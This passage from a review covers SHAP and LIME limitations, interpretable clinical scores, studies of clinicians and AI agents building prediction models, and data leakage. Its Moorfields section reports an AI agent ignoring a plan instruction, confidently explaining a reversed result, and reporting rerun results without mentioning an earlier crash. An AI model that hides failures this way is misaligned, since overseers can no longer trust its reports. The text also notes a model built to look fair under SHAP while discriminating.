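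$$\xi(x) = \operatorname*{argmin}_{g \in G}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $f$ is the complex model, $g$ is a candidate simple model, $x$ is the patient and each $z$ is an artificial variation on that patient, with $z'$ its simplified form. $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for example by limiting the number of variables. In practice:

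1. The software creates artificial patients, often thousands, by randomly changing the real patient's values.
2. It runs the complex model on each of them.
3. It weights each one by its closeness to the real patient. $D$ is the distance and $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood.
4. It selects a few variables and fits a weighted linear regression. The coefficients become the bars.

The width can determine whether a feature appears to matter. Suppose a tree-based model predicts a 10% risk for everyone with an HbA1c below 48 mmol/mol and 40% for everyone else. The patient's HbA1c is 50, and LIME samples the even values from 44 to 56. With $\sigma = 1$, only the values from 48 to 52 carry noticeable weight. The model predicts 40% for all of them, so the fitted line is flat and HbA1c appears not to matter. With $\sigma = 5$, the values 44 and 46 also carry noticeable weight, and the line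 rises by 2.6 percentage points per mmol/mol.

Real runs draw the values at random, so a run with few values below 48 gives a flatter line than a run with many. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise because distant samples get little weight. Drawing more samples reduces the noise, and fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable, but neither helps the user choose a width. Ribeiro and colleagues also suggested showing how well the simple model fits, which would at least reveal a poorly fitting line.

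KernelSHAP is a version of LIME with weights chosen to produce Shapley values. With LIME's usual weights, the contributions need not add up to the prediction. The two methods can therefore give different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement.

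### Predictors that rise and fall together

KernelSHAP usually fills in unknown values without regard to the ones it keeps. For example, it may combine a woman's weight of 120 kg and height of 1.60 m with another patient's BMI of 22. The training data contained nobody with this impossible combination, but the model's prediction for it still goes into the average. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem for any column calculated from others. It also cites researchers who exploited the problem by building a model that discriminated illegally on realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones, which made the model look fair in KernelSHAP's explanations.

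The alternative, conditional SHAP, fills in unknown values only from patients who resemble this one on the known values. This avoids creating impossible patients but can give credit to a variable the model never uses. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years in survey data on 25,535 people. Their linear model did not include BMI, but conditional SHAP gave BMI some importance because it is correlated with the variables in the model.

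Adding a redundant column to the table can also change how conditional SHAP ranks the variables. Suppose someone adds fasting glucose to the two-predictor example, and it is high in exactly the patients whose HbA1c is high. The formula that Kumar and colleagues derive for duplicated variables now gives HbA1c and glucose 9.2 points each and BMI 11.7, so BMI moves above HbA1c even though the predictions haven't changed.

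Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22. Chen and colleagues, who include both inventors of SHAP, reply that the right choice depends on the purpose. In a model of loan defaults, the version that ignores correlations was better at finding changes that would lower an applicant's predicted risk. In a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, conditional SHAP found more of the 40. Their advice is useful to an analyst who knows which version the software runs, but a clinician with a no-code tool may be unable to find out or to switch.

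### Whether another model would give the same ranking

Two predictors that carry nearly the same information can swap places in a SHAP ranking when someone retrains the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports SHAP rankings from 50 models of a standard breast cancer dataset. The tumour measurements "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped 48% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. Three other pairs flipped 28% to 42% of the time, though published studies had treated all four orders as stable. Each ranking was faithful to its own model. The paper proves that, when predictors are this closely correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and put every pair in order.

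*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single variables can fail even in simple functions with one group of correlated variables, but scores for whole groups can work. A clinician could apply this by giving all the blood-sugar measurements a single score.

Results from other patient data are mixed. In *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026), diastolic and systolic blood pressure were the top two predictors in one model trained on Framingham heart study data, but ranked much lower in other models from the same ensemble, and at the bottom in some. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (2026) resampled records used to predict opioid use disorder and compared the 100 diagnosis codes with the highest SHAP values each time. The average overlap score was 0.77, which means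 that two lists shared about 87 codes.

*Machine Learning for Sensor Analytics* compared rankings of variables in blood glucose models across different parts of the data. The rank correlation ranged from 0.49 for XGBoost to 0.68 for CatBoost, a similar algorithm, but the same few signals, such as recent glucose readings and active insulin, repeatedly ranked near the top. In *Explainable machine learning for breast cancer prediction in resource-constrained settings*, the top three variables were also closely matched across three algorithms, while some lower ones changed rank.

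Some studies report much steadier results. *Unraveling immune-inflammation-aging network interactions* models nerve pain after shingles and reports that each variable's importance typically varied by less than 3% over 100 random splits of the data. *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* found the same five variables on top in at least 98 of 100 resamples of 165 children. But the steps it lists recalculate SHAP values for the chosen model and do not mention refitting it. If the model stayed fixed, the check shows only that average SHAP values are steady across groups of children. *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission* describes a more demanding test that retrains the model on each of 100 resamples.

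The top few variables are therefore often dependable, unless they are near-duplicates of each other, but the order of lower-ranked variables usually isn't. AutoML adds another source of variation, because a new search may pick a different algorithm.

### What the theorems rule out

It is natural to read a SHAP value of zero as meaning that the variable made no difference. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, showed that this can be wrong. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Here it is with clinical labels and rescaled numbers:

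| Predicted risk | Non-smoker | Smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Not on insulin | 10% | 30% |
| On insulin | 25% | 25% |

With equal numbers of patients in the four groups, the baseline is 22.5%. A smoker on insulin has a predicted risk of 25%. If insulin comes first, it raises the expected prediction from 22.5% to 25%. If smoking comes first, it raises the expected prediction to 27.5%, and insulin then lowers it to 25%. Insulin's two effects cancel out, so it gets zero and smoking gets all 2.5 points. Yet this patient's prediction is 25% because of insulin alone and would be the same if the patient didn't smoke.

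Defenders can answer that SHAP instead measures how each variable's value moves the prediction away from the average. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that the scores would still mislead decision-makers, and that earlier advocates had promised a score of zero for any variable without influence. The defence seems mathematically right, but the critics also seem right that people will misread the chart. Huang and Marques-Silva's proof uses yes/no variables with every combination equally likely, so it doesn't show how often a real clinical model would produce misleading scores.

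The critics keep Shapley's formula but change $v$. In *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025), the value of a set of facts depends on whether those facts are enough to determine the prediction, so the smoker's insulin would get the credit for the prediction.

A doctor may also want to know whether the predicted risk would go up or down if a measurement changed slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that, for sufficiently flexible models, a SHAP value alone can't guarantee a better answer than guessing. For any rule that tries to read the direction from the SHAP value,

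$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

which is no better than a coin toss. The reason is that SHAP values must add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline, so they depend on how the model treats background patients who may be very different from this one. Someone could alter the model's predictions for those distant patients to produce any SHAP value, while leaving every prediction near this patient unchanged.

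A SHAP value can mislead even when the model is a simple curve. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score that peaks at a certain value of its only input. A person at the peak gets a large positive SHAP value, but raising or lowering the input would reduce the score.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods work correctly. In their experiments on standard datasets, SHAP performed about as well as random guessing, and LIME could do better on simple tabular data. They tested only neural networks, so it is less clear how SHAP would perform on the tree ensembles that AutoML tools often choose. They propose changing the input and running the model again. Hasan and colleagues' web page lets clinicians do this, which shows how an input affects the prediction more directly than the attribution bar charts do.

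### Neither cause nor accuracy

Even a perfect explanation of a model describes only how the model makes its predictions. In Chen and colleagues' survey data, higher systolic blood pressure lowered the predicted risk of death in a model that also included age, income and waist size. The model used whatever associations improved its predictions. The SHAP values reflect those associations, so they do not show that patients would live longer with higher blood pressure.

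The bars in a SHAP chart look just as convincing when the predictions are wrong. For the ten imaginary patients whose predicted risks were twice as high as they should have been, halving every prediction would halve every SHAP value and leave the ranking of the variables the same, so the chart would not show which version was calibrated. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) makes the related point that, in research, importance calculated from an inaccurate model need not reflect what matters in the real process.

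Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026), in *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, studied 233 patients after weight-loss surgery. Their best model had an AUROC of 0.889, and its leading SHAP variables included HbA1c and the use of glucose-lowering tablets. These variables overlap with the definition of remission, which is an HbA1c below 6.5% without glucose-lowering drugs. When the researchers used only the variables they classed as preoperative, the best AUROC was 0.707. They stress that the larger model describes patients' current status and can't predict remission before an operation. The SHAP plot could therefore describe that model accurately without helping a surgeon choose whom to operate on.

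### Models that clinicians can read directly

Kumar and colleagues identify additive models, where each variable contributes separately, as one setting in which Shapley values match intuition. In a linear model with independent variables, a variable's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the patient's value minus the average, but anyone can read such a model without SHAP.

The simplest readable model is a points score. The two-predictor example converts exactly into one, with two points for a high HbA1c and one for a high BMI. Totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 points correspond to risks of 5%, 10%, 20% and 35%. AutoScore, an open-source package for the R programming language, builds such scores from a table of patients. It ranks the variables with a random forest, divides continuous measurements into bands, fits a logistic regression and rounds the coefficients to whole points. It also plots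 performance against the number of variables, so the user can decide how many are worth collecting.

Generalised additive models keep more detail. For a yes/no outcome, they have the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(\text{age}) + f_2(\text{BMI}) + \dots$$

where $p$ is the predicted risk and each $f$ is a curve fitted to the data. A clinician can look at the curve for age, see an implausible dip at 70 and ask what caused it. The explainable boosting machine, a recent variant, builds the curves from many small trees and can add a few interactions between pairs of variables. The insulin and smoking table would need one, because the effect of smoking depends on insulin.

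A model that is easy to read can still select different predictors when the data are resampled. In the opioid study, the codes selected by elastic net, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, overlapped less between resamples (0.69) than those selected using SHAP values from boosted trees (0.77). Elastic net coefficients are also no better than SHAP values as evidence of causation.

Lundberg and Lee developed SHAP because they saw that the most accurate models for large datasets are often too complex to interpret. On ordinary clinical tables, simpler models are often nearly as accurate. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* describes a comparison in more than 220,000 heart-surgery patients, where boosted trees and random forests had an AUROC of about 0.83, against 0.82 for EuroSCORE II, an established regression score, and were no better calibrated. The review also cites a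 broad survey of prediction models that found no consistent advantage for machine learning over logistic regression. The review suggests this is because experts have already chosen the variables in such tables well, and their effects on the outcome are mostly additive.

Complex models can still be worth using. In the same heart-surgery comparison, the boosted trees seemed to have a somewhat higher net benefit, a measure that weighs patients correctly selected for treatment against those treated needlessly. According to the review, gains are likely to be larger with images, waveforms and very large linked datasets. Very simple scores can also be less accurate. ACEF predicts deaths after heart surgery from only age, creatinine and the heart's pumping efficiency, and loses some discrimination as a result. But a complex model doesn't always outperform a points score. Algeffari and colleagues'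 preoperative model had an AUROC of 0.707, within the range of 0.67 to 0.77 published for DiaRem, a points score for the same outcome, though in different patients.

*Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2023) recommends that researchers ask whether a simpler or fully interpretable model could perform as well as each complex one. Imrie and colleagues asked this when they fitted Cox regressions in UK Biobank.

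## What clinicians have built without a data scientist

In 2017, Luo and colleagues planned a direct test of whether clinicians can build prediction models on their own with the Auto-ML software. They would give each of 25 health researchers one of seven problems at random, then compare the researcher's model with one that a data scientist had built for the same problem with clinicians' help. They hypothesised that at least 60% of the researchers (15 of the 25) would reach 95% of the data scientist's accuracy. With so few people, an observed success rate of 60% would be compatible with a true rate as low as 42%.

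Most published studies are a narrower test of what clinicians can build without a data scientist, because the person using the platform is often a researcher and often evaluates their own model.

### A haemorrhage model built on Google's cloud

*The use of cloud based machine learning to predict outcome* (Hegde, Vijaysenan and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built by a team led by neurosurgeons in southern India. The team used Google AutoML Tables, a no-code service, to predict patients' condition 90 days after an intracerebral haemorrhage (a bleed inside the brain). They took 1,000 patients, the minimum Google accepted, from their hospital's stroke registry. The surgeons chose 17 variables that even a rural clinic could record at first contact, such as age, level of consciousness and the volume of the bleed. The software tried several kinds of neural network and boosted trees, and used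 less than an hour of server time.

The team did the modelling without code but used R to split the data and fit a logistic regression for comparison. One co-author works in an electronics department.

On 111 patients held back for testing, Google's model had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.74 for the regression. Yet it classified 84 patients correctly and the regression 82, a strangely small difference given the gap in AUROC. The regression was right about 39 of the 51 patients with a good outcome (76.5%) and 43 of the 60 with a poor one (71.7%). The average of those percentages is 74.1%, which is also the AUROC calculated from the regression's yes/no classifications instead of its probabilities. The same calculation for Google's model gives 0.76. Using classifications discards most of the information about how a model ranks patients by risk. Hegde and colleagues don't specify which they used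 for the regression's curve, so it is an inference that they used classifications, but that would explain nearly all of the apparent advantage of Google's model.

The regression's coefficients for diabetes also had standard errors of about 1,455, which usually means that some category contains too few patients to estimate anything. A statistician would probably have stopped there. The no-code service seems to have worked as advertised, but the comparison that the team coded itself is doubtful. The paper reports no calibration and no confidence intervals for either AUROC, and its authors want the findings validated in another region.

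Two earlier papers are often encouraging but test less. *Physician-Friendly Machine Learning* (2019) reports that Auto-Sklearn, a Python package, took about 30 minutes per dataset to match the accuracy a graduate student had reached in about 400 hours. This saves a lot of labour, but the comparison is with a student, and the package still requires some code. The clinicians who gave feedback on *ML-MEDIC* (2020), a no-code tool for comparing models, all said they would be likely to use it or something similar. Their answers show that the tool appeals to them, but are little evidence of how good their models would be.

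### Choosing whether to accept the model

*XAutoML* (Zöller, Titov and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens after the software has recommended a model. The 36 participants were data scientists, AutoML researchers and experts in other fields, including healthcare. They first saw the usual output of an AutoML run: a description of the best pipeline, its error on test data and a chart of the search. They then used XAutoML, a visual tool that adds more performance measures, explanations and a simple decision tree that approximates the model.

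When people saw only the usual output, those who knew less about machine learning tended to be more confident that they understood what the model did (the correlation between confidence and expertise was −0.33). When the interviewer asked them what it did, they repeated the task it was supposed to solve, even when challenged. After using the visual tool, most of the domain experts quickly discarded the model the software had recommended.

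That is encouraging, but the main results are the participants' own ratings. Trust in AutoML models rose from 2.8 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and agreement with "I have enough information to decide if I want to use the model" rose from 2.4 to 4.3. Everyone saw the bare output first and the new tool second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Participants completed 96% of the tasks, such as finding a given fact in the display, but reading a chart correctly doesn't show that someone can pick the better model.

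### Chatbots that run the analysis

*CliMB* (Saveliev, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) adds a chatbot interface to AutoPrognosis. The user describes the problem in ordinary language, and a GPT-4 model works through a fixed plan, from confirming what each column means to building the model and plotting SHAP values. Clinicians tried it in demonstration sessions, where a transplant surgeon built a model to predict how well a kidney would work a year after transplantation.

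For the systematic comparison, however, the researchers simulated a clinician who knew medicine and the dataset but had no deep knowledge of data science. They ran five sessions on unpublished records of British kidney transplants with CliMB and five with plain GPT-4, which could also write and run code.

| Failure | Plain GPT-4 | CliMB |
|---|---|---|
| Missed variables recorded after the moment of prediction | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
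| Missed columns of ID numbers | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Skipped cross-validation | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Filled in missing outcomes without asking | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Discarded every patient with a missing value | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Some variables, including rejection of the kidney and the cause of its failure, became known too late to use for prediction. Even after the researchers removed such columns by hand, CliMB's models explained 49% of the variation in kidney function on new data, compared with 15% for plain GPT-4. Both systems used the same language model, so the improvement came from CliMB's fixed plan and specialised tools.

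Saveliev and colleagues also mention that clinician scientists regularly overlooked late variables until the developers added a step to check for them. They give no counts, but this is better evidence about real users than the simulation. In a separate survey, 45 clinicians at a summer school watched videos of the two systems without knowing which was which, but did not build anything themselves. Of these, 37 preferred CliMB, most often for its clear guidance and interface. The developers think users need a basic understanding of machine learning, and a proficient one to use a model on patients.

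In *Large language models streamline automated machine learning for clinical studies* (2024), Tayebi Arasteh, Han and colleagues gave ChatGPT the data from four published studies. The tasks were predicting oesophageal cancer, inherited hearing loss, the heart disease cardiac amyloidosis and the spread of a rare hormone-producing tumour. The researchers described each study, asked for the best possible model and offered no advice on methods. Each analysis took less than five minutes. A data scientist with five years' experience then rebuilt the best model from each original study. The AUROCs of ChatGPT's models and the rebuilt ones differed by at most 0.011, and no measure differed significantly.

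ChatGPT's oesophageal cancer model had a higher AUROC than the original study's model (0.979 against 0.960), but it detected only 46% of the people with cancer or advanced precancerous changes. The original model detected 95%, though it also gave false alarms for 8% of healthy people, compared with 0.5% for ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's model ranked patients well, so a lower cut-off would probably have found most of the missed cases, but a clinician would have to notice the problem and ask for one. The data scientist's model detected only 50%, so it and ChatGPT's model were "not significantly different" partly because they shared the same flaw.

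The researchers operated ChatGPT themselves, checked its work step by step and used datasets that other teams had cleaned. They concluded that such tools should supplement specialist training rather than replace it.

### Unedited code for hip fractures

In *Comparing manual vs. automated machine learning and deep learning models*, Shuchami, Glebov and colleagues (2026) used records of 2,604 operations at an Israeli hospital to predict which patients aged 65 or over would die within a year of a hip fracture. They built ten models by hand. They also tested a newer combination, asking ChatGPT-o3 to write code for TPOT, the package that evolves pipelines, and running that code unchanged.

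| Model | AUROC | Deaths correctly flagged | Survivors wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-built model (XGBoost) | 0.846 | 58.6% | 9.6% |
| ChatGPT-o3 and TPOT | 0.844 | 88.7% | 36.4% |
| Logistic regression | 0.838 | 55.4% | 11.6% |

The first two models rank patients equally well but would lead to very different care. The automated model would flag more than a third of survivors for closer follow-up, while the hand-built one would miss about four in ten patients who died. Which is better depends on what follow-up costs and how much it helps, which is for the clinic to judge. The logistic regression ranked patients nearly as well, so neither the specialists' tuning nor the automated search improved the ranking much.

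No untrained users took part in this test. The researchers wrote the prompt to reproduce their own method, specifying TPOT and listing the analyses they wanted. People with medical knowledge had already checked the table. Shuchami and colleagues accept that an expert would still have to review the generated pipeline, and they describe the automated approach as a way to lower barriers.

The paper also contains an error that another reader could have caught. For a version of the automated model trained on artificially balanced data, it reports a false-positive rate of 12.9% and a true-negative rate of 83.3%. These rates must add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong. The model's other results imply a false-positive rate of about 34%.

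### An AI agent at Moorfields

The most detailed audit comes from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 a public dataset on wet macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. The dataset covers 12 years of treatment for 7,802 eyes, though the abstract calls them patients. A published analysis of the data already existed, and its author helped check the agent's work.

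The researchers ran the agent 27 times between February and July 2026. In nine runs it had to propose research questions, in nine it received only the outcomes of interest and had to write and carry out its own analysis plan, and in nine it had to follow a detailed plan. They repeated each task three times in each of three versions of the software, from an ordinary chat window to a highly autonomous mode. The analysis was meant to estimate how patient characteristics relate to later vision, not to build a risk calculator, but it used Cox regression, as QDiabetes does.

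The planning went well. All nine plans chose suitable statistical methods, and simple estimates, such as the median time to reach good vision, barely varied between runs. The code was less reliable, and it usually ran without any error message:

- Seven of the nine self-planned analyses included 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978, because the code excluded those exactly on an eligibility limit. In a separate session, the same model could recall the published figure of 5,978, but the agent did not use it to correct the count.
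- The detailed plan told the agent to leave the number of injections out of the regression formula, and explained why. All eight completed runs put it in. The published analysis found that each extra five letters on the eye chart at the start raised the rate of reaching good vision by 43%. Four of the eight runs agreed, and the other four gave 22% to 26%.
- One run divided the follow-up into too many intervals, which produced 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. This raised the C-index from 0.749 to 0.867.
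- The same run reversed another result, so that patients with better sight at the start appeared to keep good vision for a shorter time. The agent's summary called this paradoxical and explained it confidently.

A clinician could catch the reversed result because it makes no medical sense. The inflated C-index is more dangerous because it looks like a good result. Rerunning the analysis wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent often made the same mistake in all three repetitions. Two of the best plans led to some of the worst code, including one script that crashed. The agent fixed that script and reported the new results without mentioning the crash.

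The agent also skipped routine checks. None of the original runs tested Cox regression's assumption that a factor's effect stays constant over time. When the researchers explicitly asked for diagnostic tests, 17 of 18 runs carried them out. The tests showed that the published human analysis had also violated the assumption, and its code had not accounted for related records from the same patient. Agreement with the published answer was therefore an imperfect standard for judging the agent, although the agent's errors were real.

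Wu and colleagues recommend comparing the regression formula with the plan line by line, stating exactly which boundary values count, fixing the programming language in advance and checking the number of rows. A clinician should then check that the direction of each effect is plausible. They argue that this work offsets much of the time saved. In their view, the agent benefits experienced analysts, who can audit code quickly, but is risky for novices. The study did not compare the two groups, but its evidence for the risk to novices is stronger than its evidence for the benefit to analysts, because a novice could hardly have found the extra rows.

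### Clinicians and data scientists working with an agent

Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models*, kept data scientists involved. In their system, HACHI, an AI agent reads clinical notes, uses them to answer yes/no questions and fits a simple additive model with five or ten of those questions. A team then reviews the result and changes the agent's instructions or the data. Each of the two teams had one clinician, one clinical data analyst and two or three data scientists.

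The first team wanted to identify brain injuries in children who came to an emergency department after a blow to the head. The agent's first model had an AUROC of 0.92, but one of its inputs was whether the child had a brain bleed. Doctors normally learn that from a scan, and the model was meant to help them decide whether to order one. Half of the children with a recorded bleed had come from another hospital with a diagnosis or scan results. Others had results in their notes despite a filter meant to exclude them. The same model had an AUROC of 0.88 on the cleaned data.

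In the second model, a normal score on a test of consciousness appeared to raise the risk, so the data scientists required each predictor to affect the risk in a medically sensible direction. The third model scored 0.90 overall, but 0.93 at the Oakland campus and 0.71 at Mission Bay, which supplied only a quarter of the patients. Loss of consciousness was a strong predictor at Oakland, a trauma referral centre, and a weak one at Mission Bay. Giving the two campuses equal weight raised Mission Bay's score to 0.86 and left Oakland's unchanged.

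The second team predicted kidney injury after surgery. When the team saw that the default instructions covered only the patient's characteristics, not the operation, its anaesthetist suggested further risk factors. Adding surgical factors raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.70, and more precise questions raised it to 0.73. In patients from a later period, the three versions had AUROCs of 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76.

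The team needed three or four rounds of one to two hours each, a modest amount of specialist time for a model that a clinician can read. The model's raw probabilities still need adjusting before it can be used as a risk calculator. Feng and colleagues deliberately selected equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome, so the unadjusted probabilities would be far too high in an ordinary clinic.

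### What the tests support

"Usable" can mean that clinicians can operate the software, that they end up with a sound model, or that they can judge whether a model is fit for patients. The studies support some of these claims better than others.

| Study | Who operated the software | Who judged the result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegde and colleagues | Neurosurgeon-led team with an engineer | The same team | Operating it |
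| Zöller and colleagues | 36 people in guided interviews | Mainly the participants | Judging a model, weakly |
| Saveliev and colleagues | A simulated clinician | The developers | Operating it, and fewer basic errors |
| Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues | Researchers | A data scientist and colleagues | Good ranking from clean data |
| Shuchami and colleagues | Researchers | The same team | Good ranking from clean data |
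| Wu and colleagues | Researchers | An analyst and the original author | Planning, but not unsupervised analysis |
| Feng and colleagues | Clinicians with data scientists | The same teams | Sounder models with specialists present |

There is good evidence that a clinical team with a clean table can get a working model from a no-code service, and chatbots have made this easier. The evidence on whether these models are sound is mostly about AUROC, with little on calibration. The evidence is weakest on whether clinicians can recognize a flawed model without a specialist's help. None of the seven studies gave clinicians such a model and measured how many rejected it on their own.

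### Agents and AutoML platforms

General AI agents are replacing the AutoML interface, but often not the search underneath. CliMB passes the modelling to AutoPrognosis, and ChatGPT-o3 wrote code for TPOT. In the 2024 ChatGPT study, the chatbot instead chose one standard algorithm for each dataset, mostly with ordinary settings, and still matched the data scientist. This fits the UK Biobank diabetes results, where the automated search added little beyond Cox regression. If the search matters so little on ordinary patient tables, an agent that can write a few lines of standard code can compete seriously with an AutoML platform.

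A platform's more valuable feature may be its rigidity. The platform splits the data and runs cross-validation every time, whereas plain GPT-4 usually skipped cross-validation. *Agentomics* (Martinek, Gariboldi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with similar safeguards. Software the agent can't control checks that the training and validation data don't overlap, calculates the performance measures and keeps the test data out of the agent's reach. The system set new records on 11 of 20 benchmarks in protein engineering, drug discovery and gene regulation. Those fields often need custom representations of molecules, which fixed AutoML packages handle poorly. Tables of ages and blood pressures don't need them, so agents have less of an advantage with clinical tables. The most promising design for these tables is probably an agent that talks to the user and calls an AutoML package inside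 a fixed procedure.

All the tested models are out of date. The ChatGPT study used GPT-4 as it was in 2023, and CliMB used a version from January 2024. ChatGPT-o3 dates from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the Moorfields team was still testing in July 2026, is well behind the strongest public models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Newer models would very likely make fewer coding mistakes and might run the missing diagnostic tests without a reminder. They might have flagged the brain bleeds as a problem, since the evidence was in the notes. But no model seems likely to learn from the data alone which missed cases a clinic can tolerate, or how many survivors it has the capacity to follow up.

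## Data errors that automation does not catch

An AutoML platform will fit models to the uploaded table even if one column holds information that nobody would have had in time for the prediction, or the outcome column counts the wrong patients as ill. The models' performance will often look unusually good. Many of these errors are forms of data leakage, which means building or testing a model with information that would not be available for a real prediction. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) argues that leakage becomes a central concern when people use simplified tools without understanding the underlying methods.

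### An undefined moment of prediction

The longer a urinary catheter stays in, the more likely it is to cause an infection. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* (Zhang, Jiang and Wu, 2026) examined 13 reports of models that predict these infections. Ten describe a model for use around admission, surgery or catheter insertion that includes how long the catheter stayed in or how long the patient spent in intensive care, which can't be known that early.

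The same column would be valid in a model that updates its prediction every day, because on day five the staff know that the catheter has been in for five days. Whether a predictor is valid therefore depends on when the prediction is made, which the table usually doesn't record and the researchers sometimes haven't decided. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* (Ganatra, Shamim and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts deaths among children with respiratory disease but has no defined prediction time, so readers can't tell how much leakage it contains.

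Software could require the user to enter a prediction time before continuing. It can't determine the right time from the table, because that depends on the decision the model is meant to support.

### Columns that staff fill in too late

Hospitals finalise their billing codes after a patient leaves. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used only these codes to predict deaths in hospital, with records of 422,534 admissions. Its logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.976, higher than that of published models that also used data such as vital signs and laboratory results. The strongest predictors included the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care.

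A doctor would recognise those as useless for an early warning, but other columns filled in late look harmless. One of the models, for example, relied on a code for a superficial injury to the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable. Even a flag marking a condition as "present on admission" is unsafe to use, because coders add it after they assign the diagnosis code.

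Other columns reveal the outcome because they record its treatment or form part of its definition. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, cite a study that used patients' blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* describes many models that predict kidney disease from the laboratory values doctors use to define it. These models may be useful for sorting existing records, but their high AUROCs are not evidence that they can predict the disease early.

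An automated search makes the problem worse because late columns, those recorded after the time of prediction, tend to predict well. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) left such columns in hospital data and ran a simple program that repeatedly adds whichever variable most improves the AUROC, and the program selected them. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash, working as AI agents, also used late columns in ten out of ten runs each. When told that the model had to predict at admission, neither used them in any of ten runs. Claude Fable 5.1, in a chat-based test, avoided late columns with or without the instruction. Older models were less reliable. Even with the instruction, GPT-4o used late columns in four of ten runs and DeepSeek's earlier chat model in nine.

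Software can flag a column that predicts suspiciously well, and would probably catch one that records brain death. But in Bao and colleagues' tests, columns filled in after the time of prediction barely changed the AUROC. They had a larger effect on the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the flagged patients really have the event. In the mortality data that the researchers used to calibrate their simulation, including these columns raised that area from 0.242 to 0.444. A filter based on column names also failed. A record of where each column came from and when its value became available did work, but somebody who knows the hospital's systems has to supply it.

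### Information that crosses the split

Suppose a patient has four admissions, and a random split puts three in the training data and one in the test data. A flexible model can fit this patient's unusual combination of height, kidney function and old diagnoses, then predict the same outcome as in the training admissions. This inflates the test result without improving predictions for new patients.

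The clearest measurement of leakage between training and test data comes from brain scans. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* describes a comparison on a single dataset, where accuracy was 94% when slices of one person's scan could appear in both sets and 66% when each person's slices were kept in one set. The effect is probably smaller in most patient tables, which hold far less identifying detail than a scan.

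Software can prevent this error if the table has a patient identifier and the user specifies which column it is. It can also find identical rows without help. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, warn that a hospital's export can contain the same admission twice under different identifiers. A search for matching values might catch such a duplicate, but it wouldn't link two separate admissions of a patient recorded under different identifiers.

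Information from the test patients also leaks into the training data when a team processes the whole table before splitting it. If the team fills in missing glucose values with the average of all 1,000 patients, the 200 test patients slightly influence the training data. This hardly matters for a simple average, but choosing variables on the whole table can matter much more. Of 1,000 genes unrelated to an outcome, about 50 will pass a 5% significance test by chance. Because the test patients helped produce those chance associations, the chosen genes will seem to predict the outcome in them too.

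*Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth* reassesses a published model that this error probably affected. The researchers admit they made the same mistake in their own validation study and noticed it only when a peer reviewer pointed it out.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured the size of leakage errors on 2,047 general-purpose datasets by running each analysis with and without the leak.

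| Error | Average rise in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling or recoding variables using all the data | At most 0.005 |
| Choosing variables using all the data, with more than one variable per ten rows | 0.018 |
| Splitting at random when the data really change over time | 0.023 |
| Copies of test rows in the training data | Over 0.07 in extreme cases |

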